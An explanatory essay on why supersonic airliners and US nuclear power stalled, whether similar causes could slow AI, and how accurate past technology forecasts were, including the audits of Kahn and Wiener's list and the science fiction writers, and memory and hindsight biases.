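Drag is one reason supersonic airliners stalled. Engineers measure a wing's efficiency by its lift-to-drag ratio, the weight it can hold up for each unit of drag. *Concorde An Engineering Failure* explains that this ratio roughly halves at supersonic speed, so an airliner at Mach 2 needs about twice the thrust of one flying at 550 miles an hour. The flight takes less than half as long, which offsets some of the extra fuel use, but wings and engines that suit Mach 2 perform badly at take-off and landing.

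Concorde barely met these demands. Passengers and cargo could make up only about 6% of its weight, compared with 20% for a Boeing 747. With 2% less range, it couldn't have crossed the Atlantic. It burned about four times as much fuel per passenger as an airliner does today.

Drag also made supersonic flight loud. An aircraft flying faster than sound pushes a shock wave ahead of it, which people on the ground hear as a boom. The boom follows the aircraft for the whole supersonic part of the flight, along a strip 40 to 60 miles wide according to a 1970 estimate.

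In February 1964 the FAA began testing how people would react to sonic booms. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how aircraft set off eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months, starting at seven in the morning. The FAA received more than 12,000 calls, most of them complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage such as broken windows and cracked walls.

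At the end of the trial, 73% of the residents surveyed said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, which the FAA treated as a vindication. But that share had fallen from 91% near the start, and the share who were more than a little annoyed had risen from 37% to 56%, so residents were not getting used to the booms. Oklahoma City was also a favorable place for the survey, since the FAA and a large air force base were among its main employers. A national network of supersonic routes would have needed the consent of tens of millions of people without such ties to aviation.

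William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded a league against the sonic boom in 1967, and environmental groups and economists soon joined the opposition. Congress ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

Boeing's supersonic airliner project was failing well before the ban. The company had paid for the 747 itself, but it resisted paying even a quarter of the cost of the supersonic aircraft. In late 1969 the government tightened the limit on the aircraft's engine noise. Meeting the new limit would have required heavier engines and a new wing, and Boeing told officials that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production. Regulation contributed to the project's failure, but the design was already hard to sell.

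Concorde sold poorly even though the ban on supersonic flight didn't apply over the ocean. Airlines had taken options on more than 100, but then the price of fuel jumped and the 747 made ordinary tickets cheaper. Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747 to buy and to run, with about a quarter of the seats. Only the state airlines of Britain and France took any. Excluding development, *Concorde History* puts the cost of building the 16 production aircraft at £654 million, of which the two governments recovered £278 million. In the early years, only the route between London and New York made money.

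The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because its planners had little need for profits and little fear of protesters. Their supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew two months before Concorde. It was so loud inside that passengers passed each other notes, and it burned so much fuel that the state airline gave up on it.

The United States may soon lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace the speed limit with a noise limit, which would let an aircraft fly at any speed if its boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Popular Science's figure for Concorde's boom is about eighteen times that limit.

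An aircraft can meet the proposed limit by flying only a little faster than sound, at a height where the warmer air below bends the sonic boom back upward. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this in February 2025. The technique works up to about Mach 1.3, so an airliner using it over land would be perhaps 50% faster than today's but much slower than Concorde.

The ban was still in force when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reviewed the rules in late August, shortly after public comments closed. Final noise standards are due by June 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Even if the proposal becomes law, the FAA doesn't expect anyone to apply to certify an airliner because of it alone, since manufacturers also need to know how loud their aircraft may be at take-off and landing. If supersonic airliners become common in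 the decade after the ban ends, that will be good evidence that regulation mattered more than the history of Concorde suggests.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the most puzzling of the four, because it was cheap and then became expensive. Economists usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is the cost of construction without interest. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and that plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

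Costs normally fall as an industry gains experience, but the cost of building American nuclear plants rose. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 plants and found that the cost per unit of capacity rose by a factor of about 2.15 each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They also compared plants of the same design, in case a growing variety of designs was hiding savings from experience. Costs rose within all four standard designs they examined, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them.

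There are several explanations, and the disagreement among them matters here, because some would carry over to other technologies and some would not.

The best-known explanation is that regulators kept changing the rules. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) collects the evidence. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Plants under construction at the time that later opened had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

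Pielke also cites Eash-Gates and colleagues, who traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. He links these costs mainly to regulation, but Eash-Gates and colleagues give regulation a smaller role. They looked closely at the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Direct interference from safety inspections and similar checks accounted for only about 30% of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017. The rest came from design changes, such as a much thicker steel shell, and from less productive construction sites. According to one set of interviews, skilled workers were idle for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools, materials or another crew.

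Neither estimate settles how much regulation cost. The containment building was only 3 to 4% of the price of a plant in the years when its share can be checked, and its shell was made thicker partly for safety. It is also hard to tell whether a crew stands idle because of bad management or because an inspector has changed the drawings. Still, St. Lucie 2, a Florida reactor that opened after the Three Mile Island accident, took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, so good management evidently made a large difference under the same regulator.

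Arnulf Grubler, who studies the history of energy technologies, offered a more pessimistic explanation in 2010. He argued that nuclear power inherently becomes more expensive because each generation of reactors is larger and more complex than the last. If he is right, nuclear power stalled because of limits in the technology itself.

Other countries' costs can test this. A 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that the United States was an outlier and that costs had no inherent tendency to rise. By Pielke's account, the overnight cost in South Korea fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for two begun in 1997, though later ones cost somewhat more. South Korea's single state-owned operator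 built the same design repeatedly. In China the cost fell from about $5,200 to $1,300 as Chinese factories replaced foreign suppliers.

In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accuse Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus of choosing their data selectively and object to their use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. Interest is a large expense. The two newest American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, had an overnight cost of about $10,800 per kilowatt, but the whole project cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt. However, interest builds up fastest on plants that take longest to finish, so including it would probably increase the contrast between the United States and South Korea. A more serious worry, which Eash-Gates and colleagues point out, is that hardly anyone outside the industry has verified the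 Asian figures. Costs in South Korea and China may not have fallen as far as reported, but both countries kept building reactors, and fairly quickly.

Demand also mattered. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, and utilities ordered reactors assuming this would continue. Growth slowed sharply after 1973, and utilities cancelled more than 100 of the orders.

In late 2026 American regulators are approving new reactors again. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee. Patel (2026) reports in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* that on 9 November the commission issued its first permit in nearly six decades for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, for a project with the chemical company Dow. Young (2026) cautions in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that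 costs are still high and some projects are in trouble.

One of the troubled projects is in Ontario, where a utility is building the first reactor of the type planned for Clinch River. The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026) reports that the utility announced on 10 November that it would miss both its target date of October 2030 and its budget of C$7.7 billion. China's reactors generated almost no electricity in the early 1990s, but in 2025 they produced 62% as much as America's. It is therefore hard to say that nuclear power stalled as a technology, although it did stall in the United States.

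### Whether the same causes could slow AI

The physical limits in these histories are unusually rigid. Better engineering cannot reduce the speed a spacecraft needs to reach orbit, and a hovering machine must push down on the air hard enough to hold up its own weight. Computing has physical limits too, such as the heat that chips give off. But no known law fixes how much computation it takes to draft a contract or find a bug, and a better program can do the same job with less. AI could still run short of chips, electricity, data or money. The four histories don't show whether it will, because none of those technologies depended on that combination of inputs.

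Builders put up each nuclear reactor separately, in the open air, with thousands of workers who had to wait for one another. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can copy the model for almost nothing, but the data centres that run the copies and the power stations that supply them are construction projects. If these projects had the same delays and overruns as reactors, AI would become more expensive to train and use.

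Weak demand left Concorde with only one profitable route, and people may likewise refuse to pay for some kinds of AI. Companies fund research partly from sales and partly from investors who expect sales, so a long period of disappointing sales would slow progress in the technology itself.

Regulation and public opposition are the causes that apply most easily to AI. People under supersonic flight paths heard the booms and got nothing in return, and people who lose work to AI, or are harmed by someone else's use of it, could be just as angry. A serious accident could increase opposition to AI and regulation of it, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear reactors. But these causes have limits, since China and South Korea kept building reactors. The ban on supersonic flight restricted where aircraft could fly but left companies free to design them. Rules on the use of AI might similarly leave companies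 free to develop it, whereas rules on training would restrict development directly.

The politics of Apollo are a poorer match for AI. One government funded Apollo to reach one goal, and lost interest after reaching it. Several companies and governments are funding AI for many different purposes, so no single vote could end the work. They could still lose interest together, as investors often do, and a government that backs AI mainly to beat a rival might cut its support if it thought it had won.

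If Hall is right, regulation of the nuclear industry kept energy expensive, and expensive energy held back flying cars, supersonic airliners and much else. That cause would affect AI mainly through the price of electricity. If the causes were instead as varied as they appear in these histories, with the end of the Moon race in one case and poorly managed construction in another, the failures are weak evidence of a general slowdown.

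| Cause | Moon flights | Flying cars | Supersonic airliners | Nuclear power (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Propellant makes up most of the launch mass | Small rotors need great power to hover, and are loud | Wings are half as efficient; sonic boom | Minor |
| Cost | Billions of dollars a launch | High for a private owner | About twice a 747's, with a quarter of the seats | Rose about ninefold in ten years |
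| Demand | Almost none outside governments | Limited by the skill and risk of flying | Too few passengers who would pay for speed | Slowed sharply after 1973 |
| Regulation and public opposition | Minor | Important according to Hall; disputed | Noise limits, then the 1973 ban over land | Important, but its share is disputed |
| Politics | Decisive: support fell as the race was won | Minor | Prestige kept Concorde going; Congress ended Boeing's project | No single national programme, unlike South Korea |

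## Audits of old technology forecasts

A fair count of how often technology forecasters are wrong needs a complete list of forecasts written before anyone knew the outcomes, because a list compiled afterwards will be full of whichever hits or misses its compiler remembers. Few people have made such a count for forecasts that look more than twenty years ahead. The best-known attempt used a table in the 1967 edition of Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century.

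### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges from industry and universities to rate all hundred forecasts independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. Bingo: a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. Okay: a good prediction that has come true.
3. Not yet: it hasn't happened but still might.
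4. Oops: just wrong.
5. What?: as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged each forecast's eight ratings and counted the forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) lists the four forecasts that the judges rated most accurate and the four they rated least accurate.

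| Rated highest | Rated lowest |
|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, local and worldwide | Human hibernation for months or years |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Human hibernation for hours or days |
| Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers | Nuclear explosives for digging, mining and generating power |
| Many uses for lasers, from measuring to cutting | Cheap and fairly effective ground-based missile defence |

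Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields, which an earlier abstract of his paper lists: infrastructure and transport, health, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about half or less in every other field. If computers and communication made up 10% to 25% of the forecasts, then 33% to 41% of the remaining forecasts must have been correct to give the overall figure of 45%.

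The 45% depends partly on how Albright scored the ratings. If six judges rated a forecast Okay and the other two rated it Not yet, the average is 2.25 and the forecast fails, even though three-quarters of the judges thought it had come true. The judges also differed greatly over how many of the forecasts had happened. They agreed most about clear forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

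Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised that the score was so low, since he and his colleagues had found their own forecasts to be about 67% accurate. He graded Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts himself, trying to be tough, and decided that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Kahn and Wiener got 45% right, which would be a fine result for a list of long shots, but they had expected most of the innovations to arrive before 2000. They wrote that a responsible expert could be found to argue that each one was highly likely by then, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates.

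Muehlhauser thinks they meant that 90 to 95 of the hundred forecasts would come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Most people are overconfident, but by much less. When untrained people say they are 90% sure of the answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question, they are right 70 to 80% of the time.

On a milder reading, Kahn and Wiener agreed only that 90 to 95 of the innovations had a "great likelihood" of arriving, meaning a probability of perhaps 65 to 90%. Even at the bottom of that range, they would have expected about 60 successes. Muehlhauser prefers the harsher reading because of a second table in the book, which lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the possibilities in the second table were less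 likely than those in the first, everything in the first must have had a probability above 83%.

Kahn and Wiener put "true" artificial intelligence in the second table, of less likely developments, along with practical fusion power and suspended animation. It had not arrived by 2000, but the miss counts little against their forecast because they had given it low odds. They thought human hibernation was considerably more likely. Some AI researchers of the 1960s were far more confident about AI than these leading futurists were.

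The book's third table lists ten "radical possibilities" that Kahn and Wiener did not expect by 2000, if ever. They were right about all ten. Albright left these out, as auditors usually do with predictions that something won't happen, but including them would raise the score only to 50%.

In Kahn and Wiener's defence, they wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to apply to their broad scenarios for world politics and not to their tables of inventions. His reading seems right, since one of those tables is headed "very likely".

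### Earlier and later forecasts

Americans who made predictions between 1890 and 1940 had a similar record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of their predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true.

Wise also found that general technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and that expertise in the relevant field did not help. This is a reason not to defer too much to AI experts, whether or not they expect advanced AI soon. Predictions of no change did no better or worse than predictions of change, so forecasts of stagnation deserve equal doubt.

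Dan Wang read predictions from 1903 to 1970 for his essay *Technological predictions*. His impression was that most of those made before 1950 had come true and most of the later ones had not, except in communications. If he is right, that fits the stagnation form of the argument better than the track-record form, because forecasters are unlikely to have suddenly become worse in 1950. But his reading was informal, and Wise's count found a lower success rate for the earlier period.

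Some audits report much better results. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from books, articles and reports of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, and their overall accuracy was quite high.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast about military technology as true if, by 2020, someone anywhere in the world had built a system that passed its tests, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use. They chose this standard because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it. The same standard would count the supersonic airliner and the Aerocar, a flying car, as successes, even though few people ever used either.

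At the other extreme, Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded, compared with 38 to 39% of shorter ones. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 about 2020 would succeed only if the technology arrived between 2014 and 2026. These percentages therefore can't be compared with Kahn and Wiener's 45%, which includes inventions that arrived decades before the deadline.

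### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at those famous for getting something right. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to answer him in 2022 by commissioning Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, without first checking how well their predictions had done. Karnofsky had a stake in the result because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history.

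Arb gathered 475 files of the writers' books, essays and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction, and ignored the fiction. Arb's staff and contractors extracted every prediction they could find and scored each as right, wrong or ambiguous. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

They also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 to 5. A prediction got a 1 if it was already generally known, a 2 if experts agreed on it, a 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, a 4 if it went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and a 5 if there was no trend to base it on. The table gives the results that Karnofsky reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions looking at least thirty years ahead. The percentages exclude ambiguous cases.

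| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult (rated 4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

Some of the correct forecasts are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in planning, and that people would study documents and read books on their telephone screens. Heinlein got credit for a safer prediction, that there would be no time travel. But Asimov also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road, and Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983.

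All three writers did better on what technology could do than on how it would affect the economy or culture. Together, they were right about 51% of the time on technology alone and 35% of the time on the rest. Wise had found the same pattern in the older predictions. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of advanced AI, which are about what AI systems will be able to do, but less so for forecasts of how AI will then affect jobs or growth.

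The difficulty ratings deserve less trust. Asimov and Clarke scored slightly higher on their difficult predictions than on all their predictions, the reverse of what one would expect. The graders knew how things had turned out, and a prediction that came true can look more prescient than it was. Karnofsky also disagreed with some of the ratings. For example, Arb lowered the rating from 4 to 3 for Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people reach friends anywhere on Earth, which Karnofsky thought was one of Clarke's best.

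Karnofsky considers Asimov's record quite impressive, Clarke's solid but hard to judge, and Heinlein's bad. He calls the overall record "fine", meaning about as good as one would expect from thoughtful people who were not trying very hard. The three writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning. Recent AI forecasters have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours on reports and trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty. Karnofsky therefore expects their forecasts to be better than Asimov's. He says his case only needs them to be as good, because a claim about the most important event of the century is worth taking seriously even if it has a 50% chance of being right, or somewhat less.

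That last step is reasonable, but it assumes the AI forecasts are about as hard as the ones Arb graded. Advanced AI would change the world far more than a telephone with a screen would, so predicting it may well deserve a lower starting probability. More effort also doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work by a professional institute and did no better than Asimov and Clarke did off the cuff.

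### Why another grader found almost no hits

The programmer Dan Luu came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He chose forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions strictly, as written. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right, Ray Kurzweil 7%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several other futurists were too vague to score, and the few definite predictions he found from them had mostly failed.

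Luu was partly grading different people. Kurzweil is known for bold predictions, and bolder predictions should come true less often. But graders also disagree widely about the same predictions. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, citing a list on Wikipedia. Luu went through that list and found that 4 of the 59 predictions he could rate were correct.

Volunteers have also graded Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. According to Karnofsky, the predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true about as often as they were false or weakly false. Of the ratings for 2019, 52% were "false" and 12% were "true". Including the weak ratings, false outnumbered true by almost three to one. Luu noticed that the 12% was not the share of predictions that were true, because different volunteers had rated different predictions. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only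 3 of 105 were true.

Luu also objected to several of the scores for the science fiction writers. The simplest disagreement is over near misses, which Luu thinks should count as misses. Karnofsky dropped them from the calculation, along with ambiguous predictions. If all the dropped predictions count as misses, Asimov's score falls from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. That explains part of the gap between Luu and Karnofsky, but the adjusted scores are still several times higher than the ones Luu gave his futurists.

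Arb and Luu also differ over what counts as a prediction. Asimov wrote that people "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, and Arb scored this as right. Luu would not have scored it, because a statement that something may happen can't turn out to be false. He would also have excluded statements that a trend already under way would continue.

The rest of the disagreement comes from interpretation. Heinlein predicted that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this as right, apparently because autopilots exist. After a reader objected, Arb changed the score to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was wrong. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer used an OpenAI model to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten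 predictions they had both picked out, and the model generally graded more harshly.

Strict grading is right for anyone who wants to bet on a forecast or set a budget by it, but it is less suited to deciding whether to dismiss a forecast altogether. If someone predicts in 2026 that AI will do most office work by 2031, and it happens in 2034, a strict grader would mark the forecast as a failure, even though it would have been a far better guide than dismissing the idea as science fiction.

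Luu thinks the futurists failed because they knew little about the subjects they discussed and applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. He contrasts them with the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and with Microsoft's executives of the 1990s, whose memos described in detail how important the web would become. Luu's explanation conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise barely helped. Luu admits that he chose his good forecasters from memory, so they are a biased sample, but Wise's forecasters all wrote before the electronic computer was in use. If Luu is right, the failures of people like Kaku are weak evidence about AI forecasts by engineers who know the field closely, but they are a reason to be wary of forecasts made mainly by extending a curve.

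### What a hit rate can't show

A hit rate of 45% could be impressive or useless, depending on how surprising the predictions were. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to estimate the chances of the same hundred innovations, so there is nothing to compare Kahn and Wiener's score with. Karnofsky mentions two other audits, which found overall accuracies of 76% and 37%, and says both numbers are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were.

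Kott and Perconti cite one small study that had a rough baseline. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that people can foresee some developments thirty years ahead, at least in a field that changes fairly slowly.

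Hit rates also fail to distinguish overconfidence from ignorance of what is coming. Kahn and Wiener were plainly overconfident, but Karnofsky argues that their list was still informative, since nearly half of a set of interesting predictions came true. Readers can correct for overconfidence by lowering the stated probabilities. If someone today is 90% sure of advanced AI by a given date, Kahn and Wiener's record suggests a probability nearer 45%, not 5%. The record gives no clear correction for a 30% forecast, because Albright graded none of Kahn and Wiener's 30% forecasts, if they made any.

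Most audits also don't measure whether forecasters tend to expect too much, and the track-record form of the argument depends on that tendency. When someone forecasts that a technology will arrive *by* a certain year, an early arrival counts as a hit. Dixon predicted in 1998 that digital cameras would rival film by 2020. They rivaled film many years earlier, and Luu marked the prediction as correct while complaining that Dixon had underestimated the technology.

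An audit of a list of forecasts misses the inventions that nobody put on the list. Wang notes that the forecasters he read did not foresee mobile phones, the internet or software as we know it. Scientific American's report card on Asimov's 1964 predictions makes the same complaint about the internet, though it concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science fiction writers imagine. Forecasters seem to have been too optimistic about the inventions they named, but they missed some of the largest changes entirely, so their record doesn't show that the future generally brings less change than people expect.

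The forecasts that Albright graded had 33 years to come true. A forecast of advanced AI within five years leaves much less time for a late invention to arrive before the deadline, so a 45% hit rate may be too optimistic. On the other hand, developments five years ahead are easier to predict, and shorter-range forecasts did much better in the study by Fye and colleagues.

### Does the 80% for computing apply to AI?

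Albright found a success rate of 80% for forecasts about computers and communication, compared with 45% for technology as a whole. AI runs on computers, but whether the higher rate applies to AI forecasts depends on why forecasts in that field did so well.

Luck is a possible but unlikely explanation for the field's success. One of the nine fields was bound to come top, but if the field had fifteen forecasts, each with a 45% chance of coming true, twelve or more would succeed less than 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of nine such fields would do so well is about 6%. Wang's impression that communications was the exception makes luck even less likely.

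But that calculation wrongly treats the forecasts as independent. Cheap chips made home computers, business computing and cheap communication possible together. Kahn and Wiener were right about one very important trend, and the audit counted it many times. The 80% figure is better evidence that such trends can last than that people are generally good at forecasting computing.

Albright's own explanation is that the technologies behind computing and communication were already visibly and steadily improving and getting cheaper in 1967. Lower prices also let more people experiment with them, which kept the improvement going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with sustained trends of this kind. On his account, a forecast needs to rest on such a trend, even if the technology it covers uses a computer.

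Some of the computing forecasts were also fairly easy. In 1967, large companies were already buying computers, and satellites were already relaying television across the Atlantic. Engineers knew how to build these machines, so forecasters mainly had to predict that they would become cheaper, smaller and more common. But nobody knew how to build a machine that could do a lawyer's work, and lower prices alone would not have made one possible.

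Even well-placed people have missed large changes in computing. *Taking apart the roads ahead* reports that Bill Gates had to rewrite his book *The Road Ahead* in 1996, a year after it came out, because Microsoft had since reorganised its whole software business around the internet. The same paper argues that forecasts about information technology look better than they were because people forget the bad ones. Such forgetting can't explain Albright's result, since he graded a complete list, but it is a reason not to assume that other forecasters of computing did as well as Kahn and Wiener.

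AI forecasts now resemble the successful computing forecasts more than they did in 1967. AI systems that write software and draft contracts now exist, and forecasters can measure how quickly they are improving and how fast the cost of running them is falling. A forecast that such systems will become cheaper and more widely used is close to the kind that succeeded 80% of the time. A forecast that they will soon do most of the work of skilled people also depends on their gaining abilities they now lack, and audits of 1960s forecasts cannot settle how likely that is.

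## Which predictions people remember

Most people who bring up flying cars and Moon bases have never read an audit of old forecasts. They go by the examples that come to mind, which are mostly failures. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list also included satellite broadcasts to homes, but hardly anyone who sees a satellite dish thinks of it as a prediction that came true.

People stop thinking of a technology as the future once they use it every day, so the predicted technologies that still seem exciting are mostly the ones that never arrived.

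The science fiction writer Gregory Benford and the editors of Popular Mechanics collected predictions that the magazine had printed between 1902 and 1969 in *The Future That Never Was*. Some of the predictions succeeded spectacularly, as the historian Peter Turchin points out in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future*, although the collection's title suggests that most failed. In 1937 the magazine suggested that people might one day cook at home with high-frequency radio waves, which must have looked absurd. In 1951 it promised a two-seat helicopter small enough to land on a lawn.

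Some of the promises people remember were barely forecasts. In 1950 Popular Mechanics described a train that would cross the United States through a vacuum tube in about an hour. The physicist Irving Langmuir, who came up with the idea, had said only that there was no fundamental reason why people couldn't travel that fast.

The list of failures also changes over time. A commenter on Turchin's post counted AI as a big disappointment because every chatbot they had tried failed the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation, but few people would make that complaint now.

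### An invented example

Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions and 45 come true. Years later, people remember 5% of the hits and 50% of the misses. On average they remember 2.25 hits and 27.5 misses, so about 92% of the predictions they remember failed, compared with 55% of all the predictions.

The same calculation is simpler with odds:

remembered odds of failure = true odds of failure × (share of misses recalled ÷ share of hits recalled)

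Here misses outnumber hits 55 to 45, and people recall misses ten times as easily as hits, so remembered misses outnumber remembered hits by about 12 to 1. The table shows the share of remembered predictions that would be misses under other assumptions.

| True failure rate | Misses and hits equally easy to recall | Misses 3 times as easy | Misses 10 times as easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% |
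| 55% | 55% | 79% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

If misses are ten times as easy to recall as hits, people will remember ten misses for every four hits from forecasters who are right 80% of the time. A list of ten failed predictions therefore doesn't show that forecasters are usually wrong. People could produce such a list whether forecasters were good or bad, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

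When people judge old forecasts from memory, they leave out the inventions that nobody predicted, and so do audits of forecasts. Suppose that 20 important inventions arrived unpredicted, in addition to the 45 out of 100 that forecasters got right. The forecasters' hit rate is still 45%, but there were 65 new inventions in total, so the shortfall from the expected 100 is 35 rather than 55. This matters most for the stagnation form of the argument, which is about how much technology changed rather than who predicted it.

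### Experiments on memory and hindsight

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this shortcut the availability heuristic and explored it in ten studies. In one of them, volunteers listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, and the other twenty to less famous people of the other sex.

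Tversky and Kahneman asked 86 of the volunteers to write down the names they could remember. They recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 volunteers judged whether the recording contained more men's or women's names, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

The famous names were only about one and a half times as easy to recall. In the invented example, a ratio that small would raise the remembered failure rate from 55% to 65%, well short of 92%. Most volunteers still got the answer wrong because the two groups were almost equal in size, so a slight bias was enough to mislead them. But the volunteers had just heard the names, and the gap between vivid and dull memories may be much wider after fifty years.

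How people search their memories also seems to matter. In another of the studies, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five letters, such as K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask". Similarly, "things we were promised" is a familiar heading for recalling failures, and there is no equally familiar one for kept promises.

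Knowing how things turned out also changes how predictable they seem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes an experiment in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some students nothing about how each event ended. He told the others that a particular outcome had happened, which was often false, and asked them to estimate the probabilities from the account.

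Students who hadn't been told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons across the events and outcomes, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

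Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021, with 890 participants and a moderately large effect, and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. According to Sanna (2004), other researchers have found the bias in judgments of political events, medical diagnoses and labour disputes. The bias is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

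If hindsight affects technology forecasts in the same way, it now seems that anyone could have predicted satellite broadcasting and that no sensible person would have expected human hibernation, even though Kahn and Wiener put both on the same list of very likely developments. People who predicted satellite broadcasting would therefore get little credit for it.

People can also recall an extreme case without realising that it is extreme. Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) report three studies of this in *The least likely of times*. Jarrett (2005), in *Overestimating the impact of future events*, describes how the researchers asked some commuters at a railway station to remember their worst experience of missing a train, and others to remember any time they had missed one. The two groups' memories were equally unpleasant.

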